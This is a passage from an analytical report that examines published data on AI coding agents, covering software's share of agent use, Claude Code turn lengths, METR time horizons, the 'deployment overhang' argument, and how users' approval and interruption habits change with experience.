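Computing was the largest occupational group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and the sciences. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest outside computing. The main text has no percentages for these groups, and the 30% of sessions without an occupation could change the ranking. Still, people from other professions were using Claude Code to write software. In sessions that produced code, they reached a goal with verifiable evidence, such as a passed test,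 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in computing jobs.

This makes it harder to use the software share to judge how widely agents have spread. When lawyers and managers start having agents write small programs, the software share rises even though more occupations are using agents. The share could also stay at half for years while the people using agents for software changed completely.

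Johnston and colleagues found that use of OpenAI's Codex has also grown faster among non-developers than among developers, its original audience. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The study's method probably overstates growth in both groups. It classifies people by what they asked for in the 30 days before 11 June and traces their use back in time, so anyone who tried Codex in the autumn and gave up by spring is in neither group. If non-developers gave up more often than developers, their true growth was slower than the chart shows.

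Use outside programming also remains limited. Over four weeks, 17.3% of people at organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with under 1% of those with personal accounts. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the share at organisations at just above zero the previous August. For the average user in a legal job at these organisations, Codex produced 1.9% of the text they got from the two products. For all such users combined, it produced 17.6%, so a few heavy users accounted for most of the Codex text.

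Inside OpenAI the change was much quicker. Johnston and colleagues report that legal and recruiting staff got almost none of their AI text from Codex in January 2026, about 20% in early April, and 75% within another month. OpenAI put no limits on their use and ran training sessions during that time. Office staff can switch this fast under ideal conditions, but most employers don't offer them.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's account of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread through it. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

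In research, too, agents do much besides building software. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions in a study released in November 2026, and data analysis made up 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The sample contains only research, so it can't show software's share of all sessions.

These sources make it likely that agents spread well beyond programmers during 2026. But none repeats the February count of API tool calls, so it is unclear whether software still makes up half of such calls.

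### Why the shares differ

| Source | Unit counted | Software share |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Downloads of tool servers, to February 2026 | 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Sessions, April 2026 | About 80% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users, June 2026 | 68% at organisations, 59% of individuals |
| Stein | Published tools, to February 2026 | 67% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens, November 2025 | About 50% |
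| Anthropic's February study | API tool calls | 49.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | Survey answers on deployed agents, 2025 | 48% ("technology") |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | API records, November 2025 | 46% |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | Claude.ai chats, February 2026 | 35% |
| Yang and colleagues, converted by Stein | Comet queries, 2025 | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Cowork study | Sessions, May 2026 | Just under 16% |

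The type of product explains much of the range in software's share. Claude Code and Codex began as programming tools, and most of their use is for software, whether measured by sessions or by people. Claude.ai, Comet and Cowork serve a wider public, and their software shares are between 16% and 35%. Anthropic's API carries traffic from both kinds of product, and its share falls in between, as one would expect.

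The sources also define software differently. The lawyer's contract script would count as software in the February study, because the study classifies the work itself. A survey of deployments could classify it as legal compliance, and the occupational data from Claude Code would put it under law. If the lawyer had only asked Claude to explain how such a script works, the Economic Index might count the conversation as a computing task but its output as an explanation.

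## Is Claude working on its own for longer?

The longest turns in Claude Code got much longer in late 2025, but the typical turn did not. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable, so almost all the growth was in the longest 1% of turns.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January. It declined somewhat from mid-January, and elsewhere in the study Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes. Sessions have around four turns, so a turn that long comes up about once in 250 sessions. The figure is probably still precise, because Anthropic timed all interactive use of Claude Code, and even a thousandth of those turns is a large number. But the longest turns may come from a small group of unusual users.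 The shop owner's discount repair, with its five quick tool calls, could take the same time every month while the 99.9th percentile doubled.

Anthropic focuses on the longest turns because it thinks they reveal the most ambitious uses and show where autonomy is heading. It says the other percentiles stayed stable because the product grew rapidly, and inexperienced new users, who give Claude less freedom, offset longer turns from everyone else. That could be true, but the two effects would have to cancel out at almost every percentile for months. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the published figures, is that most requests are small and Claude finishes them quickly.

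### What turn length misses

A turn can get longer or shorter for reasons unrelated to how much freedom Claude has, such as how fast the model writes. In early 2026 Anthropic released Fast Mode, which makes its model Claude Opus 4.6 write 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute turn that consisted entirely of writing would take 18 minutes in Fast Mode, though Claude would do the same work under the same supervision. If Claude spent half of the 45 minutes waiting for tests to run, which Fast Mode doesn't speed up, the turn would take 31.5 minutes.

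Subagents, helpers that Claude Code starts to work on several parts of a job at once, also shorten turns. Three 20-minute parts can then be done in 20 minutes instead of an hour. Harder tasks lengthen turns. Anthropic acknowledges all of this, adds that the product itself improves daily, and says it can measure only the net result.

People can also run several agents at once, which turn length doesn't capture. Someone who runs three agents for 15 minutes each gets 45 minutes of unattended work, though no turn lasts longer than 15 minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One of the seven averaged at least 2.32 main agents at a time, not counting subagents, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That person also saved the most time by METR's estimate, though METR couldn't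 establish that running more agents was the cause.

Turn length also includes time spent waiting for tools, and a few long tool calls dominated running time in *TraceLab*. It isn't clear from the study's main text whether a request for the user's approval ends the turn, as a question does, or whether the wait for approval counts too. If it counts, a five-minute job could be recorded as an hour-long turn because the user went to lunch before responding.

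### Newcomers and the January dip

Changes in who uses Claude Code can move the 99.9th percentile even if no individual does anything differently. Suppose users produce a million turns in one week, and 1,000 of them, or one in a thousand, last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. The next week, the established users carry on as before, but newcomers add another million turns. They mostly ask for small jobs, and only 200 of their turns last more than 45 minutes.

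Now 1,200 of the two million turns, or 0.06%, last over 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is now the length that 2,000 turns exceed, so it must be shorter than 45 minutes. If 1,600 of the established users' turns and 400 of the newcomers' last more than 35 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 35 minutes. Anyone looking only at the chart would think that people had started to restrict how long Claude works on its own.

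Something like this may have happened in early 2026. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic gives as one possible reason for the dip. Another is that people may have returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work after the holidays. If the holidays mattered, they probably also inflated the early-January figure at which Anthropic's comparison ends, so the choice of end date would explain some of the "nearly doubled". There would still be a rise, since even 42 minutes is at least two thirds more than the starting level.

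Newcomers could have affected the rise as well as the dip. If most who joined in the autumn were beginners, they pulled the percentile down, and established users lengthened their turns by more than the chart shows. But if many were professional developers with large projects, they pushed it up, and established users may have changed very little. Anthropic could find out by tracking the turn lengths of everyone who joined in one month over the following few months. It groups users by experience when it studies approvals and interruptions, but the main text doesn't break down turn length this way.

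### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic argues from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, unattended work could grow a good deal without better models, as users and products make fuller use of current ones.

Anthropic's argument rests partly on the fact that turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If autonomy depended purely on capability, Anthropic would expect a sharp jump at each launch. The reasoning is sound in one respect. If people leave a model alone for 30 minutes in October and the same model for 40 minutes in November, it could presumably have worked for 40 minutes in October if someone had asked it to. But Claude Code also changed during those weeks, and an update that helped the model keep track of a long job, for example, might have made the 40-minute turn possible.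 The chart also records only the length of a turn, and a longer turn isn't necessarily a successful one.

A real gain in capability from a new model could still appear as a gradual rise in turn length, because users don't all switch on launch day, and those who do need time to learn what they can trust the model with. Anthropic also plots a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden change over a week. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound in turn length after the dip, with the release of Opus 4.6. That rebound looks more like an effect of the model than the earlier rise does.

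Anthropic's evidence from its own staff is better in one respect, because it includes success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If employees had merely stopped paying attention, the success rate would probably have fallen.

But the models improved over the same period. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and a better model needs less correction. If employees had always given Claude exactly as much freedom as the current model could handle, success would still have gone up and interventions down, without any overhang.

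Anthropic doesn't give the success rate itself, and a rise from 10% to 20% would mean something quite different from a rise from 40% to 80%. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded, but the published accuracy tests of Anthropic's system don't cover labels of this kind. The success rate is for the hardest level only, while the number of interventions appears to be an average over all sessions. That average also depends on how long sessions are. An employee who steps in 5.4 times over 18 turns is supervising as closely as one who steps in 3.3 times over 11 turns, since both average 0.3 interventions a turn.

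METR points out in its transcript analysis that people mostly use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed, so high success rates don't measure how well it would do on the tasks they keep for themselves. Those rates are therefore only indirect evidence about an overhang, which would consist largely of work that people don't yet hand over or that they supervise more closely than they need to.

Outsiders have little chance of checking such internal evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access so it could study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

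### What METR's five hours measure

Anthropic compares the length of Claude's turns in practice with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted 42 minutes, and the median turn was much shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how such estimates work. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half. Written as a formula, the chance of success on a task that takes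 a person time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those two numbers imply that *k* is about 0.58, so the model would complete about 71% of tasks that take a person an hour and 39% of those that take ten hours. For a 90% success rate, a user would have to keep to tasks that take a person about seven minutes. The five-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a careful user should leave Claude alone, because half the attempts at that length fail.

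The seven-minute figure is only a rough illustration. METR warns that measuring horizons at very high reliability would take many more short tasks than it has. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the simple curve fits short tasks badly. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small change in the success rate can therefore greatly change a horizon in that range.

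Also, the time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. If Claude were four times as fast, a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) would take it about 72 minutes. The gap between ability and practice would then be less than twofold, instead of the sevenfold gap between 289 minutes and 42, and if Claude were seven times as fast, there would be no gap.

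Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. Yet it does so in the main text, where it concludes that together they suggest the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle". The comparison can't support that conclusion. The 45-second median doesn't support it either, because a short turn isn't a sign that anyone held Claude back; the discount repair ended quickly because there was nothing more to do.

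METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and mistakes have no consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when judges assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a five-hour software horizon would correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes of that work.

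Even the five-hour estimate is uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times behind the estimates, some of which come from very few attempts or from guesses. A systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's between about two and eleven hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

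### Newer estimates

METR's estimates for later models are higher, and its original tests are no longer hard enough to measure them well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra explains that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

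METR extended the test in November, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version has tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI tests for METR to use, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

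Going by the central estimates, the horizon of Anthropic's best public model more than doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Over part of the same period, the longest turns in Claude Code got somewhat shorter. If there is an overhang, this could be a sign that it was growing. It is at least as likely that the two measures have little to do with each other over a few months, because the number of users doubled and the confidence interval for the newer model is so wide.

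Data on real work pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. One projection puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

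Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from models' scores on a different index; METR did not measure it. Readers objected to his choice of index and pointed out that some of the companies' internal tasks might have been impossible. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios are smaller, at 33 and 41, but still very large. The internal data also concern research, which is messier than fixing a discount code. Still, if models reach an 80% success rate only on research tasks of around ten minutes, people who check on them often aren't wasting much of their ability. An overhang is most plausible for well-defined programming jobs with tests, where a failure does little harm and shows up at once.

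Researchers could test the claim directly by giving one model the same tasks under light and close supervision, with the level assigned at random. If the lightly supervised work were just as good, the extra supervision would be unnecessary. Anthropic's figures come from people who chose how closely to watch, and who probably watched most closely when they expected trouble.

### Longer turns in spring 2026

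Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, has published newer figures on its customers' use of Claude Code, with data to late April 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's peak. As in Anthropic's data, most turns are short and a few are much longer, with a median of one minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes and a 99th of 27 minutes. SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions from Stanford researchers, has a median turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

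The 94 minutes doesn't show that the longest turns doubled between January and April. Jellyfish's customers are companies, while Anthropic's data include hobbyists and beginners. Jellyfish also hasn't separated interactive use from automated runs, which Anthropic leaves out. Jellyfish measures turns in whole minutes and adds one, so the lowest median it could report is one minute. It also counts time when the agent was inactive. A turn ends just before the user's next input, so if Claude finishes after ten minutes and the user replies an hour later, some or all of that hour may count.

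Jellyfish looked at a small sample of the longest runs and found that some were long because the agent was waiting. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process that builds and tests software. Another checked on something every ten minutes without producing anything, which Jellyfish describes as closer to a bot than an agent. Jellyfish then read the text of code changes from the longest feature-building sessions to find out why they had taken so long. Work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of idle waiting. Work on logins and permissions had the least idle time, which suggests more real development. Anthropic's measurement also includes time spent waiting for tests, so an unknown part of its 45 minutes may be idle too.

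Jellyfish Research also presents long turns as more productive. The longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per turn as those below the 90th percentile, but they lasted at least 94 minutes. They probably produced fewer commits per minute, because the short turns would have had to average nearly five minutes for the rates to match, and their median was one minute. People were involved for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the short ones. Some of that difference follows from the definition of a turn, because user input ends a turn and so a turn can become very long only if the user doesn't step in.

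Jellyfish's data do bear on Anthropic's point about smooth growth, because they separate turns by model. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, its successor, the figure started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models increase the time agents can run. The spike looks like the kind of jump that Anthropic didn't see in the autumn, but it didn't last, since 90 minutes is within the older model's range. Early adopters may also have been enthusiasts who gave the new model their biggest jobs, and with few users at first, a handful of very long turns could move the daily figure a lot.

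Jellyfish cites METR's trend as a sign that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. This confuses task difficulty with running time. By METR's measure, Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours in December 2025.

Anthropic's later reports mostly describe Claude's independence using measures other than the length of a turn. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this doesn't show how long they leave it alone. The study's count of actions per message doesn't show this either, since ten actions can take ten seconds or an hour. Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours per employee hour inside the company, which could come from much longer turns or from running turns of the same length in six windows at once.

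## How does supervision change as people gain experience?

The more people have used Claude Code, the more often they let it act without asking, and the more often they interrupt it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

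The rates of full auto-approval and interruption both roughly doubled with experience, but from low starting points. Even at 750 sessions, users kept some form of manual approval in just under 60% of sessions, and about 91% of experienced users' turns were not interrupted. At about four turns per session, newcomers interrupted Claude about once in five sessions and experienced users about once in three. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", whereas Anthropic treats the increase in interruptions as evidence that they are watching Claude's work.

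### Who is on the curves

Both curves cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study came out on 18 February 2026, so no account was more than five months old, and anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Someone who opened Claude Code twice a week from the first day would have had about 43 sessions and still counted as new. The right-hand end of each curve therefore covers intensive users and can't show how occasional users supervise the tool after a few years.

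Anthropic smoothed both curves with LOWESS, which calculates each point on a curve by fitting a line to the nearest data along the horizontal axis (here, the nearest 15%), with the closest data weighted most. The axis is logarithmic, so going from 10 to 100 sessions takes up as much width as going from 100 to 1,000. A curve that climbs evenly on this axis is slowing down, because the 90 sessions between 10 and 100 bring as much change as the 900 between 100 and 1,000.

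Anthropic takes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that trust accumulates steadily, but the average would also rise smoothly if people switched abruptly at different points. Auto-approve is a setting, and a person can go from never using it to always using it in one afternoon. The smoothing would also blur a real jump, such as many people switching around their twentieth session.

The shaded band around the interruption curve is a 95% Wilson score interval, a standard margin of error for percentages. The band widens at high session counts, so Anthropic can't confirm its impression that the curve flattens among the most experienced users. The usual formula for the interval also treats every turn as independent. Hundreds of turns by one person who interrupts often aren't independent, so the true uncertainty at high session counts is probably larger than the band shows.

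### From approving to watching

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also have better instincts for when to step in, and concludes that they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

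Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong page of the online shop. In the owner's first week, Claude asks for permission and the owner refuses. Months later, the owner has turned on auto-approve, sees the edit happening and stops it. The owner has caught the same mistake both times, but only the second correction is clearly an interruption. It is unclear from the study's main text whether a refused request also counts as one.

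If the study's count of interruptions leaves out rejected permission prompts, newcomers may correct Claude more often than experienced users do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts. If a turn contained five prompts, each with an independent 3% chance of rejection, about 14% of turns would include a rejection, more than the 9% that experienced users interrupt. The rise in interruptions with experience would then partly reflect users switching from rejecting prompts to interrupting Claude. That is compatible with Anthropic's explanation, but the rise would not be evidence of closer attention.

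The switch to auto-approve would have to change people's behaviour a great deal to explain the whole rise. Let *m* be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and *a* the rate in auto-approved sessions. If those two rates were the same for newcomers and experienced users, and all sessions had equally many turns, then

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5% for newcomers, and

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9% for experienced users.

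The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. A 21-fold difference is possible, because someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, but it seems large. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session. The curves are separate averages, so they don't show that the same people both auto-approve more and interrupt more. Some experienced users may auto-approve everything and hardly look, while others approve each step and interrupt often.

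Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that people watch their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So people seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work, and a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they prevent more harm.

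Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it in other ways, but found none. Those developers didn't report using more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. These findings count against a simple version of Anthropic's account, in which supervision only changes form. The survey isn't a direct test, though, because it compared developers at a single point in time and relied on self-reports.

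Both February curves also leave out some kinds of supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that people set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens, or review it afterwards. An experienced user who confines Claude to one folder, lets it work unattended and then reads every changed line is supervising carefully, but would appear in Anthropic's data as someone who auto-approves and never interrupts.

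### Other reasons the curves could rise

Claude Code's default settings could produce much of the rise in auto-approval. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Everyone therefore started with manual approval, including people who would have preferred auto-approval. If each person still approving by hand had a one-in-2,400 chance per session of discovering auto-approve and switching for good, the share of people using it would rise from 20% at session 50 to 40% at session 750 without anyone coming to trust Claude more.

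Anthropic acknowledges in the study that part of the change in supervision may be users setting up the product as they like it, and that the defaults push newcomers towards approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a model's capabilities don't alone determine its autonomy, because developers can choose how much autonomy to design into a product.

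Anthropic has since changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. If most people who joined after that date keep this setting, it would suggest many earlier newcomers approved each action because that was the default, rather than because they distrusted the product.

The February measure also doesn't cover settings between approving every action by hand and approving none. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, but 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking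 about shell commands. Some sessions that don't count as full auto-approve may therefore contain very few permission requests.

People may also stop approving each action because they are tired of doing it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, and they found that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task affect how closely people check an agent. Five sessions a day would produce a great many prompts, and someone who turns on auto-approve to get rid of them looks the same in the data as someone who has learned that Claude is reliable. Anthropic doesn't discuss this possibility alongside the February curves.

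It also does not discuss whether the people who reach 750 sessions were different from the start. Suppose 100 people try Claude Code, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 10 of the auto-approvers and 15 of the others go on to 750 sessions, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Interruptions could rise in the same way if impatient, hands-on people use the tool most.

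Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that such lasting differences between people are substantial. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and how each developer's ratings varied from one activity to another. The survey can't show whether the developers who granted more autonomy had always done so.

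*Learning curves*, which Anthropic published a month after the February study, compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Anthropic cautions that the comparison has a selection problem, because early adopters chose themselves and the data don't include people who signed up and later left. Longstanding users were much less likely to hand Claude a task with a simple instruction and more likely to refine the work with it over several exchanges. The comparison covers Claude use generally and goes by account age, so it doesn't contradict the Claude Code curves, but experience evidently doesn't always lead people to delegate more.

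Harder tasks could explain the rise in interruptions, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. The shop owner who began with a discount bug may be rebuilding the whole order system by the 700th session, which gives Claude many more chances to make mistakes. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may bring a disproportionate share of the complex tasks, and its Claude Code data show more interruptions on those tasks.

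An auto-approved turn may also last longer, which leaves more time in which to interrupt it. If a user is equally likely to interrupt in any minute of Claude's work, the chance of an interruption during a turn of *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the rate per minute. A 5% chance in a one-minute turn implies a rate of about 0.051. With that same rate, the chance reaches 9% when the turn lasts 1.84 minutes. Turns that were 84% longer would therefore account for the entire increase, even if users watched no more closely than before. Anthropic's main text doesn't give turn lengths by experience. Jellyfish's telemetry can't fill the gap, since Jellyfish Research can't tell whether a user was interrupting the agent or just giving it more context.

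Finally, the curves don't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. First sessions come from every month of the study, but few people who joined after 19 September could have reached their 750th session before winter. By then Claude Opus 4.5 was available and Claude Code had changed. Better models could have led everyone to auto-approve more, whatever their experience. They don't explain the rise in interruptions well, because a better model should need fewer corrections. Anthropic's staff, for example, intervened less per session as the models improved in late 2025, although they were presumably gaining experience too.

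### Following the same people

These explanations imply different changes in individual users' behavior over time. To test them, Anthropic could take everyone who opened an account in one month, including those who soon gave up, and compare each person's later sessions with their earlier ones.

| Explanation | What the same users' records would show if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| People move from approving to watching | A person interrupts more after turning on auto-approve, mostly in auto-approved sessions |
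| Default settings | People change the setting once and keep it, however well Claude has been working |
| Fatigue | People turn on auto-approve after periods with unusually many prompts |
| Heavy users differed from the start | Those who later reach 750 sessions already auto-approve and interrupt more in their first ten |
| Harder tasks | A person's interruption rate stays flat on tasks of the same complexity |
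| Longer turns | A person's interruptions per minute of Claude's work stay flat |
| Newer models and product changes | Auto-approval rises on the same dates among new and experienced users |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and records alone couldn't completely separate them, because a person who starts taking on harder work may turn on auto-approve in the same week. To test the effect of the default more convincingly, Anthropic could randomly assign new accounts different starting settings and see whether the groups still differed after a few hundred sessions.

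Anthropic counted each account's sessions to draw the curves, so it should be able to link a person's sessions over time. Outside researchers can't do so yet, because Anthropic's pilot for them gave each study its own random sample of conversations from a fixed period. Anthropic says it might later support research that follows the same users over time, but it would have to reconsider the privacy risks.

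### Who makes the decisions?

Auto-approval and interruptions show how people stay in a position to stop Claude, but not who chose the direction of the work. Anthropic examined that in its June 2026 report on Claude Code. Claude read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

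The shop owner is planning when she decides that customers may combine two discount codes, and Claude is executing that plan when it picks the file to edit and the test to run. Permission prompts are mostly about execution, since the user is approving a change to a file or a command to run. A user who turns on auto-approve therefore gives up a say mainly in choices that Claude was already making, and can keep control of the plan. This division supports Anthropic's view of experienced users better than the interruption curve does, although the June averages cover all users and the report's main text doesn't relate them to auto-approval.

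The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey described a similar division, with 53% giving the agent high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning. But counting decisions doesn't measure their importance. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and one of those could matter more than everything the user decided. An execution decision can also have serious consequences, for example if it leads to a command that deletes a database.

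Claude does more work between messages when it makes more of the decisions. It usually takes about 10 actions per message, but this falls to about eight when the user makes more than 80% of the execution decisions and rises to about 16 when Claude makes more than 80% of the planning decisions. Anthropic found that about 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per message, and approving each of those by hand would be very tedious.

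### Expertise is different from time spent

The June report also compares novices with experts, defined by their apparent expertise in each session rather than by how long they have used Claude Code. Claude rated that expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to one task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when it reconciles the accounts.

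Unlike the February curves, which measure how often people have used the tool, the five-point scale measures what they know about the job. On that scale, the shop owner could still be a novice in the 700th session, and the accountant could be an expert in the first.

In a typical novice session, each message led Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the type of model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas the raw difference is 140%.

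Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because a precise, detailed message is a sign of expertise and also gives Claude more to do. Experts may just be better at describing a long piece of work, so the gap isn't enough to conclude that they trust Claude more.

These figures can illustrate how much the unit matters when measuring interruptions. Suppose newcomers on the February curve had turns of five actions, like novices, and experienced users had turns of 12, like experts. Newcomers would then interrupt once per 100 actions (5% divided by five), and experienced users about 0.75 times. With experience, the interruption rate would rise per turn but fall per action. Experience is not the same as expertise, so the true figures could well differ, but Anthropic's chart would be more useful if it also showed interruptions per action.

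Sessions with more expert users succeed more often. Anthropic's strictest measure is verified success, which requires Claude to judge that the person achieved their goal and to find at least one firm sign of it, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The rates of at least partial success were 77% for novice sessions and 91% to 92% for those rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit therefore comes from working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise adds little.

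Experts also recover more often when something goes wrong, such as a test failing or the user getting frustrated. Such sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. In 19% of these novice sessions, the work failed without Claude writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic cautions that experts' troubled sessions tend to involve harder problems, which may explain part of the gap. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the gap could equally understate the experts' advantage.

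These comparisons hold the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors constant. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the controls can't correct for that. A user whose session goes smoothly has little reason to sound confused, and may get a higher expertise rating partly for that reason.

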